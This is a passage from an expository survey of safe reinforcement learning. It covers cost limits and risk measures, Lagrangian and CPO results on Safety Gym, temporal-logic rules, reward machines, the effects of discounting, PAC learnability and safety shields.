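*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studied three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. It proved that each can express tasks that no reward based on the current step can capture, and gave efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. In one counterexample, an agent with two states and two actions must take a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If a reward makes both optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so taking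 the same action in both states is also optimal. The penalty of 200 fails for the same reason.

Constrained problems belong to a larger family called convex Markov decision processes, in which the goal depends on how often the agent takes each action in each state. The family also includes imitating an expert and exploring widely. Fixed rewards cannot express all of these goals, but the problems can be solved as a game between the policy and a reward that changes during training, much as the multiplier changes the penalty.

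Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked which goals a reward can express. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, and proved that a reward can express those preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice, and the fifth concerns how preferences change when an extra step comes first. They showed that the preferences behind a cost limit can violate two of the standard axioms, independence and continuity.

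Independence requires that if A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C. With a 0.5% limit, always taking the long route is better than always taking the short one, because the short route breaks the limit. Suppose a coin toss now decides between each of these policies and the long route. The long-route policy is unchanged and earns 8. The short-route policy becomes the 50–50 policy, which meets the limit and earns 9, so the preference reverses, violating independence.

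The 50–50 policy is better than the long route, which is better than the short route, so continuity requires some mixture of the 50–50 policy and the short route to be exactly as good as the long route. No such mixture exists, because adding any amount of the short route to the 50–50 policy breaks the limit.

One response is that a cost limit poorly describes what anyone wants. If each crash does the same harm, it is odd to ignore the first five crashes per thousand trips and treat the sixth as unacceptable. On this view, the designer should decide how bad a crash is and penalize each one accordingly. But outside parties, such as regulators or insurers, often set the limit, and the designer must meet it whether or not it fits a theory of rational preference. Bowling and colleagues' result shows what a designer gives up by choosing a limit, but not which response is right in a given case.

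### What a limit on the average leaves open

In Safety Gym, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step normally costs 1. A robot that spends exactly 25 steps in a danger zone in every episode has an average cost of 25. So does a robot that stays out of the zone in 96% of episodes and spends 625 steps there in the other 4%. Both meet a limit of 25 on average cost, but stricter constraints distinguish between them.

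| Measure | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 25 | 25 |
| Chance that an episode costs more than 25 | 0 | 4% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |
| Expected excess above 25 | 0 | 24 |
| Highest possible cost | 25 | 625 |

A chance constraint, also called a value-at-risk constraint, caps the second measure. It doesn't account for how bad the worst episodes are, so 4% of episodes at a cost of 26 would count the same as 4% at 625. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, as in the third row, so it reflects their size. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) constrains the expected excess, in the spirit of CVaR. The strictest constraint requires every episode to stay within the limit.

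To respect a limit on each episode, an agent must know how much cost it has accumulated. A robot that has used 24 of its 25 unsafe steps should behave more cautiously than one that has used none, even if both are in the same place. Jiang and colleagues therefore add the running total to the state and deduct from the reward once the total exceeds the limit. They proved that the form of the deduction determines the constraint. A fixed deduction for each episode over the limit gives a policy optimal for some chance constraint, and a deduction proportional to the excess gives a policy optimal for some limit on the expected excess. An infinite deduction keeps every episode within the limit.

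A penalty can therefore replace some of the stricter constraints, but the designer sets the size of the penalty rather than the tolerated probability, and has to train the agent to find out what probability results. For a limit on expected cost, the theorem guarantees only that a large enough penalty meets the limit. In the two-route example with a 0.5% limit, the formula requires a penalty of at least 400 points per crash. The vehicle then always takes the long route and earns 8, although 9 was possible within the limit.

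### From Safety Gym to the current methods

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms on 18 Safety Gym tasks, in which three kinds of robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The limit on expected cost was 25 per episode. PPO and TRPO, two standard policy-gradient algorithms, received no information about costs. The researchers also tested a version of each with a Lagrangian multiplier.

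The fifth algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), works out a new penalty weight at every update. It looks near the current policy for the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) explains that the prediction contains several errors because the algorithm estimates costs from a limited sample, replaces the true reward and cost functions with simpler approximations, and solves the resulting equations only approximately.

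The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, with PPO's result set to 1.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess over the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian agents removed nearly all of the excess cost but lost two thirds or more of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but also more than half of the excess cost. This surprised Ray and colleagues, because Achiam and colleagues' original CPO paper had found the opposite. On the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian agents barely learned the tasks, with rewards of 0 and 0.054. The researchers tuned each algorithm by hand and ran each task three times, and they caution that better tuning might improve the results.

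None of these agents had a fixed penalty, so the experiment does not show that a well-chosen K is worse than a multiplier. Nangue Tasse and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing their learned penalty with TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on one Safety Gym task. In the original version of the task, where episodes continue after the robot enters a hazard, their agent explored more safely but struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. The comparison was uneven because their agent tried to avoid hazards altogether, while the others were allowed to spend 25 steps in them.

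*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to these tasks, includes robots that several agents control together. When two agents controlled a four-legged robot with a speed limit, adding a Lagrange multiplier cut the cost from 894 to 0 and the reward from 4,260 to 2,423. The researchers called the Lagrangian method a dependable baseline with limitations.

The main limitation is that the multiplier adjusts with a delay. The agent breaks the limit while the multiplier is still too small, and once the multiplier has grown too large, the agent becomes overcautious until it falls again. One remedy is PID control, an engineering method that adjusts the multiplier according to how far the cost currently exceeds the limit, the accumulated excess, and how fast the excess is changing. Belouadah and colleagues instead rely on their smooth penalty, which acts as soon as the agent exceeds the limit. They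 make it weaker where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost, so that the agent does not overshoot.

Their 2026 results on four navigation tasks, again with a limit of 25, show how these methods compare. Each entry gives reward, then cost.

| Task | PPO with multiplier | CPO | PPO with PID multiplier | CSPO (Belouadah and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, reach goals | 27.70 / 26.8 | 26.67 / 27.4 | 6.23 / 24.6 | 27.11 / 24.0 |
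| Car, press buttons | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.85 / 33.3 | −1.36 / 32.7 | 0.70 / 23.4 |
| Point robot, reach goals | 21.78 / 22.0 | 22.58 / 26.9 | 6.36 / 25.1 | 23.79 / 23.7 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 9.05 / 24.1 | 7.02 / 25.0 | 1.39 / 24.0 | 10.15 / 24.4 |

The plain multiplier from 2019 is still competitive. It ended within the limit on five of the study's nine tasks and exceeded it by 0.5 to 5.5 on the other four. PID control did well on several of the speed-limit tasks but earned little reward in navigation. CSPO ended within the limit on all nine tasks. On one of them, a running robot called HalfCheetah, the algorithm of Zhang, Vuong and Ross also stayed within the limit and earned more reward, 2,871 to CSPO's 2,008. CSPO also has its own setting, which the researchers fixed at 0.85 for the speed-limit tasks and 0.3 for navigation.

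All of these benchmarks allow dozens of unsafe steps per episode, which gives the algorithm plenty of data for adjusting the multiplier λ. If the limit were one crash in a billion trips, the algorithm would have almost no data. Suppose it updates λ after every 1,000 trips and one batch contains a crash. The measured crash rate is 0.001, about a million times the limit, so λ jumps. Each crash-free batch then lowers λ by only a millionth of that jump, so λ needs about a billion trips to return to its earlier value.

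## Rules in temporal logic and their translation into rewards

Penalties and cost limits both depend on a program that counts unsafe events. To check a rule about a sequence of moments, such as the three-second rule for the hot-water valve, that program must keep a record of the past. Designers can write such rules precisely in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs.

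### Two rules as formulas

An LTL formula combines statements that are true or false at each step, such as "lava" (the agent is in lava) or "slow" (the vehicle is moving slowly). It uses "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), along with four operators that refer to time.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G a | a is true at every step from now on |
| F a | a is true now or at some later step |
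| X a | a is true at the next step |
| a U b | b becomes true at some point, and a stays true until then |

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses three classic control tasks as temporal logic formulas. Keeping a pole balanced is G up, getting a car up a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is F G up ("eventually, always up").

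The rule "never enter lava" is simply G ¬lava. The rule "after a warning, stay slow until clear" takes more care. A first attempt is

G(warning → X(slow U clear))

This formula means that at every step, if there is a warning, the vehicle must stay slow from the next step until the all-clear. The X operator gives the vehicle one step to brake.

This version has a flaw that is easy to miss. U requires the all-clear to come eventually, so if the signal breaks and never clears, a vehicle that drives slowly for ever still violates the formula. The designer probably wants the weaker operator W, which lets a stay true for ever if b never comes:

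G(warning → X(slow W clear))

The English sentence could have either meaning. Writing it in logic makes the designer choose one, but both formulas look right at a glance, and the designer can easily choose the wrong one.

### Safety, liveness and the bad prefix

A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite opening part, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can repair. For "never enter lava", a bad prefix is any record that includes a step in lava. For the warning rule with W, it is any record in which the vehicle speeds up after a warning and before the all-clear.

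A liveness property, such as F goal, requires that something good eventually happens. It has no bad prefixes, because an agent that hasn't reached the goal after a million steps may still reach it later. The version of the warning rule with U combines safety and liveness. A vehicle can break it by speeding up, which can be detected immediately, or because the all-clear never comes, which no finite record can establish.

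A program can detect the step at which a safety rule is broken and deduct points there. A liveness rule has no such step unless the designer adds a deadline, as in "reach the goal within 200 steps". Deadlines are clumsy to write in plain LTL. Yang, Littman and Carbin point out that "a holds for 100 steps" needs a formula with 100 terms. Designers therefore often use related languages with built-in time limits.

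### A monitor with three states

A program can check the warning rule without storing the whole history by using a finite automaton, a device that is always in one of a few states and changes state according to what is true at each step. Three states are enough if a warning and an all-clear never come at the same step.

| Current state | What is true at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No warning | Normal |
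| Normal | Warning | Warned |
| Warned | All-clear | Normal |
| Warned | No all-clear, vehicle slow | Warned |
| Warned | No all-clear, vehicle fast | Violated |
| Violated | Anything | Violated |

Suppose the vehicle drives fast at step 1, receives a warning at step 2, slows down at step 3 and speeds up at step 4 without an all-clear. The automaton is in the normal state after step 1, the warned state after steps 2 and 3, and the violated state after step 4, so these four steps are a bad prefix. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) note in *RECREG* that every safety rule in LTL has an automaton of this kind, which detects exactly the rule's bad prefixes.

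The agent needs the automaton's state too. Suppose driving fast is forbidden only while a warning is active, and the vehicle observes only its position and speed. The agent can't tell whether a warning is active, so it can be sure of obeying the rule only by driving slowly everywhere.

The standard solution is to combine the states into pairs (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's. After each action, the environment moves to a new s′ with the same probabilities as before, and the automaton updates q according to what is true in s′. With 10,000 environment states and three automaton states, the combined problem has at most 30,000 states. The probability of breaking the rule is the probability of ever reaching a pair in which q is "violated".

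The program can now detect a violation of a rule about history from a single state, just as it can detect a crash. The designer can deduct K points when the automaton enters "violated", or assign that step a cost of 1 and set a cost limit. All the methods for penalties and cost limits then apply unchanged.

Part of logic's apparent advantage over penalties therefore comes from the memory that the automaton provides. A designer could create the same learning problem without LTL by adding a "warning active" variable to the vehicle's state and deducting points for speeding while it is on. If an experiment gives the automaton's state to the logic-based agent but not to the penalised one, the result may show only that remembering the warning is useful.

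Logic also makes the rule easier to write and read. Software builds the memory from one line of text, which helps most when several rules interact. Three rules with three states each can have 27 combinations, and a programmer who tracks them by hand may get some wrong. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) adds that someone else can check a trained policy against the formula, regardless of how the agent learned. The translation usually takes little computing time. According to *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), practical rules rarely nest their operators deeply, and existing tools can build their automata in milliseconds.

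### True or false, a probability, or a margin

Temporal logic provides three numerical measures of safety. The first is the truth value of a formula on a single trip. For G ¬crash, this is 1 if the vehicle never crashes and 0 if it does. The second is the probability that the formula is true. For the two-route vehicle, this is 1 − 0.01p, where p is the probability of taking the short route.

The third number is the margin by which a run satisfied or violated the formula. It comes from signal temporal logic (STL), a logic related to LTL but designed for measured quantities. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) defines STL using basic statements that compare a measurement with a threshold, and operators that have time windows. For example, G[0,10](distance > 2) means "for the next ten seconds, keep more than 2 metres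 away".

Suppose the vehicle's distances from an obstacle are 5, 3.5 and 2.4 metres, which exceed the 2-metre threshold by 3, 1.5 and 0.4 metres. G requires the statement to hold at every step, so the margin is the smallest of these, 0.4. If the closest distance had been 1.7 metres, the margin would have been −0.3. For F, the margin is the largest value in the window. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

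Using the margin as the reward gives the agent more information than a true-or-false result. Passing at 2.1 metres earns a lower reward than passing at 4 metres, even though both obey the rule, so the agent can learn from near misses, much as it can with a graded penalty.

But a high average margin does not imply a high probability of obeying the rule. Suppose one policy always has a margin of 0.4 metres, and another has a margin of 3 metres on nine runs out of ten and −1 metre on the tenth. The second policy has the higher average, 2.6 metres, so an agent that maximises the expected margin will choose it and break the rule on a tenth of its runs.

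Margins also depend on units, so the choice of units implicitly weights the conditions in a rule. In the rule "distance above 2 metres and speed below 10 metres per second", the overall margin is the smaller of the distance margin and the speed margin. If the designer measures distance in centimetres instead, the distance margin becomes a hundred times larger, and the speed margin will usually decide the result.

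None of the three numbers includes the reward for the task. If the two-route vehicle maximises only the probability of satisfying G ¬crash, it always takes the long route, however much the short one pays. To take the reward into account, the designer can set a minimum probability, as Goodall and Belardinelli do, or give the formula a weight λ and maximise

8 + 2p + λ(1 − 0.01p)

The vehicle switches to the long route when λ exceeds 200, the same threshold as for a plain penalty. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) uses a weight like λ to combine a task reward with an LTL constraint. It derives the correct weight under certain assumptions, but according to the paper, designers often cannot tell whether those assumptions hold.

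### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that also determines the reward at each step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an office robot that must deliver coffee without stepping on the decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the robot picks up coffee. If the robot reaches the office while the machine is in the second state, it earns 1 point and the episode ends. If it steps on a decoration, the episode ends with no reward. The reward for entering the office is therefore 1 or 0, depending on whether the robot has already picked up coffee.

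The warning monitor becomes a reward machine if the designer assigns a reward of −K to the move into "violated" and 0 to every other move. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with one state. Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it cannot express rules that require counting without limit.

The agent can use the machine's structure to learn faster. Suppose the vehicle drives fast along a stretch of road with no warning active. The program contains the rule, so it can add a second, imagined record of the same step with the automaton in "warned", where the same action leads to a violation. The agent can then learn that speeding after a warning is penalised without having done it. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these counterfactual experiences, and *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) uses the same idea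 with LTL formulas. An ordinary penalty, which the agent sees only as a number after each action, does not allow this.

This technique works only for the part of a violation that depends on the rule. Whether a fast car skids on ice, for example, depends on the road, and an automaton cannot supply that experience. The technique therefore does little to address the argument from rare accidents. Like an ordinary penalty, a formula in the reward does not keep the agent safe early in training, as Yüksel and colleagues observe.

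If every episode ends, an exact translation is simple. The program runs the automaton to the last step and gives a reward of 1 if the formula held and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected reward equals the probability that the formula holds, as *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* proves for formulas about finite runs. However, a single reward at the end gives the agent little information about which action mattered.

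### How discounting distorts a rule

Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, which can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose policy A breaks a safety rule with probability 0.1 at step 1 and never afterwards, while policy B is certain to break it at step 500. If the aim is never to break the rule, A is better, since it succeeds 90% of the time and B never does.

Now let a violation cost 1 point, multiplied by γᵗ if it happens at step t. With γ = 0.99, the expected penalties are

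A: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099

B: 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

The learner therefore prefers B. Raising the penalty to a million points does not help, because it multiplies both figures by a million. A large penalty can make up for discounting when the alternative is a policy that never fails, as in Massiani and colleagues' shelf example, but here both policies can fail.

Raising the discount factor above about 0.9954 makes the learner prefer A. But if B failed at step 5,000 instead, the discount factor would have to exceed about 0.9995. For any fixed discount factor below 1, a late enough failure has almost no effect on the discounted return.

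Discounting is defensible if the vehicle's working life is short. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance that the run ends after each step. If the operator retires vehicles after about a hundred steps on average, few of them will reach step 500, and B is the safer policy. But engineers more often choose 0.99 because their algorithms learn well with it, and in that case it doesn't reflect how long the vehicles will be in use.

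### What Alur and colleagues proved

Alur and colleagues asked whether a designer could avoid this distortion by choosing a better reward. Their first theorem concerns the formula F b, "eventually reach b". They construct a small environment with fixed states, actions and labels but unknown transition probabilities. They prove that, for every reward machine and discount factor, there are transition probabilities for which some policy maximises the discounted reward but not the probability of reaching b.

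In the proof, the agent can choose between an action that leads straight to the goal and one that leads to a waiting state from which it never reaches the goal. Any correct reward must favour the first action by some definite amount. The probabilities then change slightly, so that the first action sometimes leaves the agent permanently unable to reach the goal, while the waiting state has a tiny chance of sending the agent to the goal at each step. The second action now reaches the goal with certainty, though usually very late. The discounted rewards barely change, so they still favour the first action.

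For example, suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point. The first action succeeds immediately with probability 0.95, while the second leads to a waiting state that the agent leaves for the goal with probability 0.001 per step. With γ = 0.99, the first action has a value of about 0.94 and the second about 0.09, even though the second always succeeds eventually.

Alur and colleagues state that the proof adapts easily to safety rules and also covers rewards that depend on the entire history, so giving the reward more memory does not solve the problem.

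The theorem applies when the designer must fix the reward before knowing the probabilities, as is normal in reinforcement learning. Discounted rewards can still work in a given environment. The paper restates an earlier result that, for each environment and formula, a known construction gives the right policy once the discount factor is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the unknown probabilities.

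Learning normally produces only nearly optimal policies, and Alur and colleagues also prove that no step-by-step translation of safety rules into discounted rewards can guarantee that a policy nearly optimal for the reward is nearly optimal for the rule. The proof uses a difference in how the two respond to small changes in probability. Suppose an agent can stay in a safe state for ever. If staying is perfectly safe, it satisfies the rule with probability 1. If each step carries a one-in-a-million risk, the agent will eventually fail, and the probability is 0. A tiny error in the estimated risk can therefore change the probability of satisfying the rule from 1 to 0, whereas it changes discounted returns only slightly. The result holds even if the translation also modifies the environment, provided that each step of the new environment uses at most one step of the old.

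### What an agent can learn from samples

An algorithm could also work with the formula without translating it into rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin examined which formulas an agent can learn from experience with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and must not depend on the transition probabilities.

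They call a formula finitary if some fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. They prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. "No crash in the first 1,000 steps" is finitary, but "never crash" is not.

The idea behind the proof is a pair of environments with a starting state and two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p, action 2 leads to a bad state with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second environment, the actions are swapped. Until the agent leaves the starting state, it has no evidence about which environment it is in, and it can only guess. The number of samples N must satisfy

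N ≥ log(2δ) ÷ log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples for p = 0.001 and 1.6 billion for p = 10⁻⁹. The agent does not know p, which can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of samples is enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin also tested existing algorithms in this environment and found that the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of success rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety rules as a class.

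*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) notes that long-run average rewards are not PAC-learnable either, so the problem is not specific to logic. It comes from objectives that depend on an unlimited future. Discounted rewards are PAC-learnable, but only because the distant future hardly affects them. With γ = 0.99, an event 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004. This discounting also makes the learner prefer policy B.

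Adding a time limit is often reasonable, since a delivery trip ends and most training episodes have a fixed length. The theorem then permits a guarantee, but ruling out rare accidents still takes many samples. With ε = 0.01, the guarantee allows a crash probability up to one percentage point above the minimum. Getting within one in a billion of the minimum requires ε = 10⁻⁹, and the permitted number of samples grows accordingly.

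### Counting late violations in full

One response is to change what the algorithm discounts. Voloshin and colleagues start from an automaton in which a run satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often. In their example, action A leads to an accepting state that the agent revisits every second step. Action B leads with probability 0.6 to an accepting state that the agent revisits every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 1 point per visit, A is worth about 50 and B is worth 60, so the learner chooses B despite its 40% chance of failure. A discount factor closer to 1 does not change this.

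Their method, eventual discounting, applies the discount only when the agent visits an accepting state, so the time between visits has no effect. In the example, A is then worth 100 and B is worth 60. They prove that the resulting policy's chance of satisfying the formula falls short of the best possible by at most

2 log(1/γ) × M

where M is the largest expected number of accepting visits, over all policies, in runs that end up violating the formula. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, the loss is at most about 2 percentage points.

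For a safety rule, however, the method in this form changes nothing, because every step before a violation counts as an accepting visit and the discount still applies at every step. A policy that fails at step 500 makes about 500 such visits, and the bound on the loss comes to about 10, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by attaching a cost to reaching "violated" and not discounting the steps before it, so early and late violations incur the same cost. They use this cost to train a backup policy that takes over when an action looks too dangerous.

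Long-run average reward also counts late violations in full. The reward machine gives 1 point per step while the rule holds and 0 forever after a violation. A run that never breaks the rule averages 1 in the long run, while a run that breaks it at any time, even at step 500, averages 0 because a finite number of earlier points does not affect an infinite average. The expected average therefore equals the probability of obeying the rule, which is how Alur and colleagues prove that average rewards can express safety rules exactly.

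| What the learner optimises | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted penalty, γ = 0.99 (lower is better) | 0.099 | 0.007 | B |
| Discounted penalty, γ = 0.999 (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.606 | A |
| Eventual discounting, 1 point per safe step, γ = 0.99 | 90 | 99 | B |
| Undiscounted cost of reaching "violated" (lower is better) | 0.1 | 1 | A |
| Long-run average, 1 point per step while the rule holds | 0.9 | 0 | A |

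For other LTL formulas, an average reward that depends only on the current step is not enough. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. Under such a reward, a car that never visits the station has the same long-run average as one that visits once, because a single visit does not change the average. A reward machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, solves the problem. The paper proves that a suitable reward machine exists for every LTL formula, and that an algorithm can learn an optimal policy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1. This does not contradict the PAC result, because learning in the limit does not bound how long the algorithm takes.

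Learning from long-run averages is harder in practice, and the methods often need restrictive assumptions. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, developed an algorithm for agents that learn continuously, without restarts. They report that it reliably found optimal policies, including on tasks where earlier methods failed. But the guarantee covers only rules that can't be broken in any finite number of steps, which excludes "never enter lava". It also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is usually not true of a robot that has fallen into lava.

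Another approach is to guess the smallest transition probability in the environment. An algorithm that knows this probability can give a PAC guarantee for reaching a goal. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, run learning in stages. At stage k, the algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and it also halves the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure. The guess is wrong at first but eventually becomes right. The chances of failure add up to a finite total, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and every policy learned after some stage is optimal. The result also applies to LTL, because software can turn any LTL objective into a problem of reaching certain states.

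On nine standard benchmarks, the learned policy's success rate settled at a median of stage 2. The algorithm also computes upper and lower bounds on the best possible success rate. On the benchmark that Palasamudram and colleagues describe in detail, these bounds began to converge only around stage 16, so the user had a good policy long before having evidence that it was good. The user also cannot tell when the guess about the smallest probability has become right. If the environment contains an accident with a probability of one in a billion, the guess is not right until stage 30.

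## Shields that block unsafe actions

When a formula is translated into a reward, the agent can still break the rule while it learns. A shield instead blocks actions that could lead to a violation throughout training. A program identifies these actions beforehand, using the formula and a model of the environment. The agent's reward does not have to account for safety.

### Finding the states to avoid

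Suppose a delivery drone has to get around a building. At each step it must move one cell north or one cell east. The wind blows from the southwest, so a gust can turn either move into a move northeast. The building fills column 4 in rows A, B and C, and the drone is past it once it reaches row D. This example is adapted from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

The algorithm marks the building's cells as unsafe. It then repeatedly removes every cell in which every action could lead to an unsafe or already removed cell, and it stops when a round removes nothing.

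In round 1, the algorithm removes 3A and 3B. From 3B, a move north ends in 3C or, with a gust, in 4C, which is part of the building. A move east ends in 4B or 4C. A drone in 3A has the same problem one row lower. In round 2, the algorithm removes 2A, because a gust can carry the drone from there to 3B whichever action it chooses. In round 3, it removes nothing. The shield then allows an action only if every possible outcome is one of the remaining cells.

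| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | past the building | past the building | past the building | past the building |
| C | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| B | north, east | north | removed in round 1 | building |
| A | north | removed in round 2 | removed in round 1 | building |

A drone in 1A is therefore not allowed to fly east, although the building is three columns away and it could not crash in a single step. The algorithm treats the wind as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome, and the remaining cells are called the winning region. Without wind, the removed cells would be the doomed states of Massiani and colleagues' theorem, from which failure is certain. The algorithm's running time grows only linearly with the size of the model.

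When a rule depends on past events, the program runs the same algorithm on pairs of an environment state and a monitor state. In the hot-water tank example, Alshiekh and colleagues obtained a game with 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which up to 2 litres per second can flow in and possibly nothing flows out. Computing the shield required these flow limits but not the relationship between the heater's energy use and the water level, which the agent has to learn.

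The algorithm ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-billion gust counts as much as a common one. In the two-route example, the shield blocks the short route because a crash is possible there, and the vehicle always earns 8. If the long route also had a 0.1% crash risk, the algorithm would remove the starting state and there would be no shield.

The designer still decides which events the model treats as possible, even though there is no penalty or limit to choose here. Leaving out a one-in-a-billion gust of wind as negligible effectively sets a probability threshold that the formula does not record.

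### Offering a list or overriding a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of safe actions. PPO and deep Q-learning, both widely used, have versions that do. Post-shields work with any agent, including one that has finished training and receives no information about the shield. Pranger and Könighofer let the user choose what replaces an unsafe action, which could be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent rates highest.

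With a post-shield, the designer must also decide what the agent learns from a rejected action. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. The agent can receive a penalty for the rejected action, so it learns to avoid that action without ever causing the violation. Or it can receive the reward for the replacement action, which gives it no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions. Neither option guarantees that the final policy is safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Replacing actions can also disrupt learning if the algorithm credits the reward to the wrong action.

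### Safety and minimum interference

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that shields of this kind guarantee safety and minimum interference. Safety means that no run breaks the rule and the agent always has at least one allowed action. Minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only when it has to.

Both guarantees depend on the model. The first holds as long as the environment does only what the model permits. The proof of the second takes an action that the shield has blocked and constructs an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, in which every event the model permits has some chance of happening. In that environment, the blocked action creates a positive probability of a violation, whatever the agent does afterwards. The observations so far cannot rule out that this is the real environment. So if the model includes gusts that never occur, the shield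 will block some actions that are harmless in practice and still count as minimally interfering.

A shield also preserves the convergence guarantees of learning algorithms. The environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges to the best policy in such processes still converges. This argument requires that the shield does not change during training and that the agent can observe the shield's state.

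One of the original experiments compared using a shield to using a large penalty. A simulated robot in a 9-by-9 grid had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Synthesising the shield took two seconds. The shielded robot never broke a rule and learned faster than the unshielded robots. An unshielded robot with an ordinary penalty eventually reached the same score, but one with a large penalty did not.

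This was early evidence that blocking can work better than raising K, but the comparison favoured the shield in two ways. The shield was built from an exact map of the grid, which the penalised robots had to discover for themselves. The shielded robot also ranked three actions at each step and received a penalty for each one the shield rejected. It could therefore update its estimates for up to four actions per step, and some of the extra speed may have come from these additional updates.

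### Allowing a small probability of failure

An agent often cannot rule out failure. A drone, for example, may be unable to avoid every aircraft that behaves erratically, so a shield that allowed only actions certain to be safe would keep it on the ground. Probabilistic shields instead measure each action's risk, which is the probability of a later violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. Model-checking software can compute this risk for every state and action. The calculation usually covers a fixed number of steps, because over unlimited time even a tiny risk per step can make failure nearly certain.

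Pranger and Könighofer's software allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold that the user sets. If no action passes, it allows only the least risky ones. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compared each action with the safest alternative. Their δ-shield, which they presented again in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), allows an action if

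δ × risk of the action ≤ lowest risk of any action in that state

This δ is a ratio, not a limit on the probability of failure. At δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows everything. At δ = 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. Because the test is relative, the shield always allows at least one action, even in a state where every action is dangerous.

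The ratio causes trouble when the safest action has no risk. In the two-route example, the lowest risk is zero, so any δ above zero blocks the short route, even if its crash risk were one in a billion. If the long route instead had a crash risk of 0.1%, the short route would be ten times as risky, and the shield would allow it whenever δ is at most 0.1.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They first estimated how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. The shield then looked ten steps ahead. Because it could ignore which dots were left, its model of the largest maze had about 10¹² states instead of 10⁵⁰, and the calculation took about six hours.

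| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
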